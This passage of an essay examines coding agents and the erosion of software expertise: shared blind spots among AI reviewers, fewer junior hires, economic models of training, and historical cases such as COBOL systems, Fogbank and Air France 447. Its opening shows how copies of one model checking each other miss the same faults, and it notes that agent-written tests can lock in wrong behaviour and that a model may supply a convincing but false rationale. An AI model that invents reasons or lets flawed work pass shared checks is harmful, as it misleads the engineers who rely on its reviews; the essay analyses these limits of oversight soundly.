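Using more agents to check the work seems the obvious answer to a shortage of reviewers. It works well if the reviewers miss different faults, and badly if they all miss the same ones. Suppose a change contains 100 faults, of which $b$ are invisible to every copy of the model. If each reviewer misses any other fault with probability $q$, the number that survives $k$ reviewers is

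$$b + (100 - b)\,q^k$$

In each column below, a single reviewer misses 20 faults. In the second column, 10 of those 20 are faults that every copy of the reviewer misses.

| Reviewers | Survivors with no shared blind spots | Survivors with 10 shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 4 | 11 |
| Three | 0.8 | 10 |

A team that measures only one reviewer can't tell which column applies to it. If the second column applies, a third reviewer adds cost but almost no benefit.

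Nobody has measured $b$ for coding agents, but there are reasons to think it isn't zero. Garrity found that Claude put 91.5% of flaws in the two most serious classes, while human maintainers put 51.3% of the same flaws there. A second copy of Claude with the same instructions would probably rate them similarly. Different models may share weaknesses too. Bai and colleagues' eight models all failed on the same 100 problems, although some of those may simply have been hard.

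Programs that people write separately can also fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Copies of one model have much more in common than those students did.

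Separating the writer from the reviewer, as Sumner did, stops the reviewer from accepting the writer's reasoning, and it caught real bugs in Bun. But it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Both copies had the same training, so if one had not learned how Zig's checks differ from Rust's, the other had not either.

Shared mistakes are most damaging in tests. According to daily.dev's summary, two-thirds of the lines the agent added to .NET were tests, and such tests may encode incorrect behaviour. If an agent misreads the shop's delivery rule, it may write code that charges members abroad the wrong amount and then a test that expects that amount. The test will pass, and the next agent will treat the wrong price as a requirement.

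Bun's port was safer because its most important check was a test suite that existed before the agents started. A new feature has no such suite. A model from another company might catch some of the first model's mistakes, but it couldn't reliably check the delivery rule unless somebody at the shop specified what members abroad should pay.

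## Where the next experts would come from

An engineer who can spot that a passing test enforces the wrong delivery price has usually worked on software for years. Junior programmers start with small jobs, such as correcting a rounding error in a payroll program. A senior colleague might send the fix back because it would underpay staff who changed contracts mid-month, which teaches the junior something about payroll that isn't in the manual. After a few hundred such jobs, the junior can often predict which changes will cause trouble. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, call entry-level tasks "the curriculum" through which people learn the skills for senior work.

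Coding agents are good at these small jobs. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), based on interviews with 14 software engineers, found that entry-level work now tends to go to senior engineers working with AI. The work gets done, but juniors miss the chance to learn from it what the seniors already know.

### Who pays to train a beginner

The economist Gary Becker explained that firms are reluctant to pay for training in general skills because a rival can hire the worker as soon as the training is over. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes how firms usually get round this by selling the work that juniors do while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's review of contracts.

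Suppose a junior programmer costs $90,000 a year in pay and $30,000 in senior colleagues' time, and does routine work worth $110,000. Training this person costs the firm $10,000 a year. If an agent can do the same work for $20,000, the junior's work is worth no more than that to the firm, and training costs at least $100,000 a year. To bring that cost back down to $10,000, the firm would have to pay the junior nothing.

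A firm that stops training therefore saves the whole $100,000 but bears only a small part of the harm from the later shortage. If it employs 1% of the industry's engineers, roughly 99% of that harm falls on other firms and their customers, which economists call an externality. Firms may all see the shortage coming and still not train anyone, because each would be paying to train experts its rivals could hire.

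### Years before anyone notices

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how long the shortage takes to appear. An industry has 1,000 experts, and 4% of them leave each year. Forty trainees start each year and become experts eight years later, so the number of experts holds steady. If $E_t$ is the number of experts in year $t$ and $m$ the number of trainees who finish, then

$$E_{t+1} = 0.96\,E_t + m$$

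Now the industry halves its intake to 20. The number of experts stays the same for eight years, because the trainees who finish in that time started before the cut. After that, $m$ is 20 while 40 experts leave, and the total falls towards 20 / 0.04 = 500.

| Years since the cut | Trainees | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 160 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 160 | 908 |
| 18 | 160 | 832 |
| 25 | 160 | 750 |
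| Long run | 160 | 500 |

In year eight, the industry is paying for half as many trainees and has lost no experts, so the cut looks like a pure saving. It takes another 17 years for half of the eventual loss of experts to occur.

Reversing the cut works just as slowly. If the industry notices the shortage in year 13 and goes back to 40 trainees a year, the number of experts keeps falling until year 21, when it reaches about 794. Seventeen years later, there are still about 100 fewer experts than at the start.

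*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates a similar delay for software, where a junior engineer whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior system design work until 2030 to 2035. Today's supply of senior engineers is therefore very weak evidence of how AI affects training.

The model leaves out some ways an industry could adapt. If experts retired later because of higher pay, and only 3% left each year, their number would settle at 667 instead of 500. 500 experts would also be enough if each could look after twice as much software with the help of agents.

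### What the economic models assume

Economists have built more detailed models of the same problem. They agree that AI can stop people from becoming experts, but they make different assumptions about when it does.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) ask whether seniors still benefit from training juniors. Juniors have no money and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so they can compensate the senior only with work. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that AI affects this exchange in two opposite ways. It raises the level of skill at which juniors become useful, because they must do better than AI alone, but it also raises what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help.

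Garicano and Rayo find that training is at least as profitable as before AI if the ceiling is more than $e$ (about 2.72) times the floor. A simplified version of the argument shows where this number comes from. Let a fully trained person produce 1 unit of work a year. The senior quickly teaches the junior enough to produce $x$, then passes on the rest just fast enough to keep the junior from leaving. The junior's output then grows at the interest rate $r$, so each year's work is worth $x$ in today's money, and the training lasts $\ln(1/x)/r$ years. The senior's profit is

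$$\frac{x \ln(1/x)}{r}$$

which is highest when $x = 1/e$, or about 37%. If AI alone produces less than 37% of what a trained person does, it replaces only work below the level at which the junior would have started anyway.

Suppose AI alone does work worth $50 an hour and a trained engineer using AI does work worth $200. The engineer's work is worth 4 times as much, so training is not at risk. If a better model does $100 of work an hour alone but raises the engineer's output only to $220, the engineer's work is worth only 2.2 times as much. Training then becomes shorter and less profitable, and further progress in AI could end it. The conclusion therefore depends on whether AI's output grows faster when it works alone or when an expert uses it.

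This model covers one senior and one junior and, as Afrouzi and colleagues point out, includes no externality. It can show that training is profitable for a firm, but not that firms train enough people for everyone else.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, looks at the whole economy. People spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. Novices do routine work alongside experts and pick up skills that nobody has written down. They have no savings, so they can't pay experts enough to keep them on when a machine does the routine work for less. Firms therefore automate more entry-level work than is good for later generations, and growth slows by

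$$\Delta g = 100\,(1+g)\left[1-\left(1-a\,x^{1/\theta}\right)^{\theta/T}\right]$$

percentage points a year. Here $g$ is the earlier growth rate (0.02), $a$ the share of entry-level work that firms automate, and $x$ now stands for the share of growth that comes from passing on skills (0.65). The spread of skill among experts is $\theta$ (0.5), and $T$ is the length of each career stage (20 years).

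Automating 5% of entry-level work lowers annual growth by 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by 0.35 points. In the 30% case, Ide also includes a one-off productivity gain of 7% from AI. Slower growth cancels that gain within 20 years and leaves output in 2100 about 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

The result depends most on the assumption about $x$. If passing on skills accounts for half as much of growth as Ide assumes, the 0.35 points shrink to 0.08. Ide also leaves out new ideas that AI produces, a serious omission now that AI proves famous conjectures. Ide uses the calculation only to show how large the effect could be, not to forecast it.

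Afrouzi and colleagues allow for a better outcome. In their model, managers use AI to create new kinds of work, some of which gives beginners a chance to learn. Where people learn a lot on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In the good one, firms automate little, beginners learn quickly, and cheaper AI speeds up their learning. In the bad one, firms automate most entry-level work, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero. Firms' profits are about the same in both, so firms have little reason to prefer the good one, and workers bear almost all the loss from the bad one.

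The hopeful half of this result depends on AI creating new work that beginners can do, because work that only experts can do won't train new experts.

### Whether shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study what a whole community knows in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how databases behave under heavy load, and knowledge of the particular case. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system again, but gains little from explaining the bug online, even though the explanation would help many other people. If an agent repairs the system, the engineer has less reason to investigate, and nobody writes the explanation.

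The model measures general knowledge by its precision $X$, which changes from one period to the next like this:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda E_t} + \Sigma^2$$

Here $E_t$ is the community's total learning effort, $\lambda$ is the general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and $\Sigma^2$ is how fast the world changes. If people stop learning, their knowledge goes out of date. For example, with no effort and $\Sigma^2 = 0.25$, $X$ falls from 1 to 0.8 after one period and to 0.5 after four.

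The paper's title refers to an outcome in which general knowledge disappears completely. This outcome is stable only if effort responds very strongly to its reward, with an elasticity above 4. At that level, a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than a third. If the AI's advice is also accurate enough, the community eventually loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at the start. With a lower elasticity, AI still reduces general knowledge, but it settles above zero.

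The main model allows collapse partly because it also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge and that everyone in a generation is identical, so they all cut their effort together. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include older specialists who maintain knowledge for its own sake or for the people they teach. Even a small, steady contribution from them would keep knowledge above zero. Acemoglu and colleagues get a similar result when they extend the model so that AI produces some general knowledge.

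Complete collapse therefore seems unlikely in software, where many people write and teach without being paid and AI can now make discoveries. A partial loss is much more plausible. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, because people asked AI instead.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, connect the loss of experts to the cost of checking AI's work. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling while the cost of checking it stays tied to human time. In their model, a person's cost of checking is the wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, divided by the stock of experience, so halving experience doubles the cost. In the earlier example, doubling the $40 cost of each review would raise the cost of an accepted change from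 $90 to $170.

Their equation for the stock of experience $S$ separates three ways of learning:

$$\dot{S} = \delta\,T_e^{\gamma}\,(T_m + \sigma T_{sim})^{1-\gamma} - d\,S$$

$T_e$, $T_m$ and $T_{sim}$ are the time spent on study, routine work and simulated practice. The number $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, is how well simulation substitutes for real work. The importance of theory is $\gamma$, the speed of learning is $\delta$, and the rate at which experience fades is $d$. If routine work halves and nothing replaces it, people gain new experience 43% more slowly when $\gamma = 0.2$ and 13% more slowly when $\gamma = 0.8$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, replacing each lost hour of routine work takes two hours of simulation.

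Catalini and colleagues argue that $\gamma$ is well below 1 for many important jobs, and that AI could build very good simulations. There are no good measurements of $\gamma$ or $\sigma$ for software. In their model, experts' corrections to an AI system also reduce the need for experts, because developers can use the corrections to train its successor.

### What has happened to entry-level hiring

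Junior hiring has fallen, but AI is only one of the likely causes. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare workers of different ages in the same occupations. Ide reports their best-known result, that employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% after the technology arrived, while it held steady or grew among older workers.

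The weakness of this method is that other things happened to those occupations at the same time. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and US interest rates began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. A company that has hired too many people usually stops recruiting before it lays anyone off, which hurts beginners most.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found a way to separate the effect of AI from these causes. They studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code with GitHub and so had regular contract reviews with it. Firms found it easier to buy GitHub's Copilot assistant during a review, and the review dates had been set before Copilot existed. Some firms therefore adopted Copilot earlier than others because their reviews happened to come earlier.

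One year after a review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers than similar firms that had not yet been reviewed. A review raised the chance of adopting Copilot by only 20 percentage points, so the effect on firms that adopted it because of a review was much larger, about 29% fewer technical hires a quarter. These firms hired roughly 40% fewer junior software engineers, but just as many experienced ones. They dismissed no more people than before.

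This is the best evidence that AI itself reduces junior hiring. Reviews had no such effect before Copilot went on sale, and no such effect on the hiring of accountants afterwards. Vacancies also took no longer to fill, so firms were not simply struggling to find candidates. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the result does little to promote Copilot.

In the same study, the monthly hiring rate also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024, so AI is not the whole explanation. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 to wider causes, and they warn that studies like the payroll one may wrongly count that part as an effect of AI.

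If a whole industry cut its junior intake by 40%, the number of experts in the stock model would settle at 600 instead of 1,000. The study did not show an industry-wide cut of that size, because the juniors whom large firms turned away may have found work at smaller ones. But its data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions. Agents that complete whole tasks could reduce junior hiring further.

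More recent figures cover more of the economy but are weaker evidence about causes. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study work, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the trend from 2005 to 2019 predicts. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the two organisations say the missing workers were never hired, and they name interest rates and pandemic hiring as possible causes alongside AI.

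The size of that gap depends on which growth trend is extended. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and found a gap twice as large. The report's figures on beginners are smaller and don't depend on the choice of trend. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed.

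Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* that advertisements for beginner software developers fell by 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay rose sharply. Part of that fall is a return to normal, because hiring was still elevated after the pandemic boom when the four years began. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* reports that large technology companies in South Korea have mostly stopped openly recruiting junior engineers and now hire experienced people as they need them.

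Remote work is another possible cause, because it is harder to train a beginner from a distance. McKinsey cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who think remote work explains much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, concludes that AI has probably had little effect on total employment but may partly explain graduates' difficulties.

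Trainees who aren't hired now won't be experienced engineers in eight years, whether the cause is interest rates or AI agents. The cause matters more for how long the drop in hiring will last. Hiring could recover if interest rates fall, but firms that stopped hiring because an agent does the work have no reason to start again.

University enrolment can make the shortage last longer, because students choose their subjects years before they look for work. In the seven years after the dot-com crash of 2000, the number of students newly choosing computer science at American research universities roughly halved. If today's students react the same way, firms that want juniors again in 2030 will find fewer graduates to hire. The wait for new experts would then include a four-year degree as well as the eight years of training.

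### Other ways to become an expert

AI might replace some of the training that it takes away. A junior can ask a model to explain the same function 20 times without taking up a senior colleague's time, and in some of the experiments described earlier, people who used AI for explanations learned well. But cheaper teaching alone wouldn't make training juniors pay off for firms as it once did. In the example above, an AI tutor that halved the cost of seniors' time would save the firm $15,000 a year, while the junior's routine work has lost $90,000 of its value.

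A tutor would help much more by shortening training. If juniors became experts in four years instead of eight, the same 160 trainees would produce 40 experts a year, or the industry could keep its 1,000 experts with half as many trainees. No experiment has yet followed juniors long enough to show whether AI can do this.

Cheaper software could also increase the demand for engineers. If agents halve the engineering time each program needs and customers order three times as many programs, the industry needs 50% more engineers. Raymond and Dillon's estimates include any such growth at the firms they studied, and in the first year it was too small to prevent a loss of junior coding jobs. Demand could still grow later, or at new companies.

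More demand won't necessarily help beginners. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that when automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work pays better but fewer people can do it. That fits with higher senior pay and fewer openings for beginners. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) counts 1.3 million new roles created by AI, but these include data annotators, who label examples for training models and learn little about maintaining software.

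Raymond and Dillon found no clear fall in junior technical jobs that involve less coding. They estimate that Copilot cut the share of junior hires going into coding-heavy roles from 72% to 52%. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring another beginner when the tasks required judgement and knowledge of the context, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Firms could therefore keep more juniors by giving them this kind of work from the start.

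Supervising agents is the most obvious source of such work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a career in customer service where a beginner first handles the calls AI can't, then checks its answers for quality, and later designs its conversations. In software, Roychoudhury and colleagues expect engineers to turn what people want into specifications a machine can check, and to judge whether those specifications are right.

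*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that learning to write specifications can't replace learning to write code, because someone who can't read and debug code can't specify correct behavior in enough detail. It recommends teaching both together from the start, but nobody has yet tested how engineers trained this way turn out. A beginner who only approves an agent's work is in much the same position as the students who let an agent build their game and then struggled to explain it.

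Juniors' mistakes also do the firm more harm when they learn on harder work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm where AI does all the work that the firm has written down as rules. Juniors can learn only on the remaining work, which is the hardest, and they have to do some of it without help. Beginners used to make their mistakes on easy jobs, where a senior could quickly correct them. Now the firm has to accept worse results on difficult jobs, where customers may notice.

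Agents may improve so much in the next eight years that the industry needs far fewer experts. Each firm that stops hiring juniors is in effect betting on this. If the firm is right, it saves the cost of training people it didn't need. Otherwise, it will have to compete for the remaining experts with every other firm that made the same bet, and new trainees will take another eight years to become experts.

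## What happened when the people who understood a system were gone

Governments, weapons makers, airlines and hospitals have all lost, or feared losing, expertise they depended on. Their experience gives some idea of how long the harm stays hidden and how much recovery costs. Something else also went wrong in every case, so none of them isolates the cost of the lost knowledge.

### COBOL in government

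Governments and banks used programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, for payroll, taxes and benefits. Many of these programs still run, although most of the people who wrote them have retired.

In the spring of 2020, lockdowns pushed new claims for unemployment benefits in the United States from a little over 200,000 a week to about six million. Congress also added $600 a week to benefits and extended them to self-employed people, so states had to change their programs' rules while handling record numbers of claims. In April, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked for volunteers who knew COBOL.

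It is unclear how much COBOL was to blame. The historian Mar Hicks reports in *Built to Last* (2020) that New Jersey's breakdowns came from the website where people filed claims. It was written in Java, a newer language, and the COBOL program behind it kept working. Florida had replaced its whole system in 2013 for about $77 million, and the new system also failed badly. However, the economist Michael Navarrete estimated in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* that card spending fell 2.8 percentage points further in states whose benefit systems ran on COBOL, because payments arrived later. But a state that has kept the same software for decades may also have neglected its website and call centre. The estimate therefore reflects the harm from old systems in general, and the shortage of programmers may account for a small part of it.

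*Information Technology* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement. They are 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight use outdated languages such as COBOL. The hardware is often much newer than the software. One tax system is 51 years old, but its oldest hardware had been in use for six months. Agencies can buy new computers when they have the money, but people who can read the old code are scarce and may charge a premium.

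Replacing such systems takes a long time. By February 2025, agencies had replaced three of the ten systems that GAO named as most urgent in 2019, and they don't expect to finish replacing one of the others until 2035. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records and abandoned the first three attempts. One reason is the complexity of the old software. An earlier GAO report with the same title, *Information Technology* (2016), lists 162 COBOL subsystems behind Social Security's retirement benefits and attributes cost and schedule problems in replacing the software to that complexity.

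The savings have also been slow to arrive. According to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), a central fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. Twenty-four of them were expected to save a combined $1.06 billion, but have so far saved $13.5 million.

These figures mostly predate agents that can work on a codebase for hours, so they don't show what AI can do for old systems. In an early example, Morgan Stanley told the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2025 that its in-house AI tool had turned nine million lines of old code, some of it COBOL, into plain-English specifications. The bank estimated that this saved its engineers 280,000 hours of working out what the code does, or an hour for every 32 lines. The engineers still did much of the rewriting.

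Agents ported Bun and GitHub's Copilot runtime quickly, so translating the code is probably no longer the hard part. But as in other rewrites, checking that the new program's output matches the old one's would preserve the old program's mistakes, so somebody still has to work out which odd results the law requires.

This case is the closest of the four to AI-built software because the lost knowledge is about programs. Here the knowledge was lost gradually, as a generation retired. A team that merges agents' code without reading it can lack an understanding of its own software on the day of the first release.

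### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, and the government later dismantled the production line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed Fogbank again to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

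NNSA recognised the risk at the start and planned to open a new plant two years early to leave time for mistakes, practise in a small pilot plant meanwhile, and look into a substitute material. The new plant instead opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. The pilot plant lost its funding to other weapons programmes and got only some of it back. NNSA dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again, although its own review of an earlier warhead project had warned that this assumption is "often wrong".

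In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty, 18 years after production had stopped. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited. (Some accounts give $92 million, but they count the $23 million twice.)

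TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article about the fault from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their modern plant made a purer material than the old one had, and the warhead needed an impurity that the old process had left in. The original makers had never documented the impurity, apparently because they didn't know it mattered.

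In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denies that it ever forgot the recipe but concedes that the departure of experienced staff made the job harder. The two accounts are compatible if the recipe NNSA kept was incomplete. In that case, even the original staff might have been unable to explain the failure, though they could perhaps have noticed sooner that the new material was different.

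Bad management explains part of the delay. GAO notes that the new plant's late start matches the programme's one-year delay almost exactly, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning did at least as much damage as the lack of trained staff. The $69 million is a poor measure of what the lost knowledge cost because it includes the cost of bad planning and leaves out the new plant, which NNSA had always intended to build.

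An agent that rewrites an old program can easily repeat the mistake made at the new plant. A tidy rewrite would remove the trailing space that a bank's computer once required, because the space looks like an impurity. Recovery should be much easier in software, however, because an engineer can put the space back and rerun the program in minutes, while each of NNSA's experiments needed a working chemical plant.

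### Bainbridge's argument and Air France 447

Fogbank's makers had left, but people can also lose the ability to do a job while they are still employed to supervise it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. The argument runs roughly as follows:

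1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires practised hands and a working knowledge of the process. Both fade without use, and classroom teaching can't replace them because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback.
3. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, so the job then demands more skill than usual. An operator who wasn't in control also doesn't know the current state of the process. In manually run plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.
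4. Watching doesn't work well either. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. And if the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.
5. The better the automation, the less practice the operator gets. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

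Bainbridge also explained why the harm takes time to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so the plant is "riding on their skills", which later operators won't have. Software is still in its first generation of supervisors, because the senior engineers who now supervise agents learned by writing code themselves.

*Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* applies the argument to coding agents. The programmer has to catch rare mistakes, while the agent takes over the work that used to teach programmers how the system works. The comparison is weakest on time, because a pilot can't stop the aircraft to think, while a reviewer can leave a change unmerged until tomorrow, run more tests or ask a colleague. Bainbridge accepted that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they aren't rushed. The argument therefore applies most strongly to outages,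 and to reviewers with so many agents' changes to check that they have little time for each.

Air France flight 447 is the best-known example of a sudden handover from automation to people. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off when the readings became inconsistent. The aircraft was still flying normally, and valid readings came back after about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

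In its final report in 2012, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the two co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had never learned to do this on the job either, because airliners normally cruise on autopilot. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became very low and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

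In response, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines in January 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, because constant use of the autopilot doesn't maintain manual skills. Its European counterpart gave similar advice that year. A US rule then required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall, but airlines had until March 2019 to comply, almost ten years after the crash.

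*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) gives some direct evidence of which skills fade. It reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots were rusty at reading the instruments and controlling the aircraft, but mostly still able to do both. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. If thinking skills do fade faster than handling skills, that would be a problem for software engineers, whose work is nearly all thinking.

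### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Medical researchers have come closest to measuring such a loss as it happens. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to assist with colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing about one in five of the cases they would have found earlier.

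The study was observational, with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI and no random assignment of patients to it. Critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 when those done with AI are included, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below the original rate and suggests that something besides skill had changed. In one randomised trial cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, so it is unlikely to have made these doctors worse while they were using it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Sánchez treats this kind of evidence as a reason for further research, not as proof.

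A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of patients with at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more.

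| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After they stopped using it, their results were about the same as before they started, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, but the margin of error allows for a fall in their detection rate of about five percentage points, from 28% to 23%. The trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

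Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who are used to AI pointing out polyps may look less carefully on days without it, and recover once they stop using it entirely. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians, who found no more polyps with AI than without it, never relied on it.

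Two other studies also found no harm, but both are weak. Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, saw no decline in unaided detection over three years, but the doctors may have improved through ordinary experience in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the work of only six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies.

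The evidence so far doesn't establish that AI makes these doctors less skilled. But that is little reassurance for programmers, because a doctor using this kind of AI still guides the camera and looks at every part of the bowel. The AI is like a tool that underlines suspicious code, whereas a coding agent does most of the examination itself.

### Whether AI can bring the knowledge back

In the first three cases, everyday operation gave little warning of trouble. Benefits went out, the old warheads stayed in service and autopilots flew the planes. Gaps in knowledge and skill appeared when somebody had to change a program, restart production or take the controls. In the colonoscopy case, hospitals routinely record how often doctors find something, so researchers could look for a decline within months. Few software teams keep a comparable record of how well their engineers repair a system without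 AI.

In software, the same automation can help people recover what they have forgotten, an advantage the other cases lacked. NNSA's records left out the ingredient that mattered, and a pilot can't relearn to fly in the minute after the autopilot disconnects. But if a team still has a program's code, it has an exact description of what the program does. An agent could do in days the kind of recovery that took NNSA years. For example, it can trace how a benefits system calculates a payment, write an explanation, and test it by predicting the payments for thousands of invented claims.

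The reasons behind the code are harder to recover if nobody documented them. An agent can search old emails and statutes for them, or list the program's oddities so somebody can ask the last few people who might remember. If those people are all gone, the team has to guess.

People also have to learn what the agent recovers, and Bainbridge and Naur both hold that reading a good explanation isn't enough. Morgan Stanley's specifications could cut the time its engineers spend studying an old program from months to weeks, but the engineers would still have to make some changes themselves before they could work on the program without the tool.

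A team can also get this help only while it has access to a capable model. If it waits until it has lost that access, it will have to recover the knowledge by hand or with a weaker model.

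## Ways to keep repair possible

While a team still has its agent, it can use the agent to prepare for losing it. The team can do some of this preparation itself, and some belongs in its contracts. Other measures need a law or public money, because whoever pays for them gets only part of the benefit.

### What a team can do

To limit cognitive debt, Storey proposes that at least one person on the team should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. Tavantzis and colleagues found several versions of this rule, which they call a comprehension gate. In one, the agent quizzes the developer about the new code and blocks the change until the developer can explain it.

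In the earlier example, an accepted change costs $90 and takes 40 minutes of a reviewer's time, including the failed attempt. If the reviewer spends another 40 minutes understanding the accepted version, the cost rises to $170, still far below the $480 for doing the job by hand. But a reviewer who could accept 12 changes in an eight-hour day can now accept only six. If the agents produce more than that, a backlog builds, or reviewers start to approve changes without checking them properly.

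Having only one person who understands each change is also risky. If 15% of engineers leave each year, 39% will have left after three years, and nobody remaining will understand 39% of the changes. If two people understand each change and leave independently of each other, that share falls to 15%.

Recording the reasons for a design prevents intent debt and costs much less. One sentence would have explained that the bank's computer required the trailing space. Some practitioners have an agent draft such notes from its conversation with the developer. Somebody has to check the draft, because a model can produce a convincing but false reason when it lacks the real one. Even good notes can't replace experience with the code, as Naur's compiler story showed.

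Limiting the size of changes makes reviews more reliable. One developer's rule is never to generate more code than they can review in one sitting. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) describes about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 to 400 lines. Cohen's company sold a code review tool, though, and the larger changes may have differed in ways other than size. Reviewers who check small changes separately can also miss a problem that appears only when the changes are combined.

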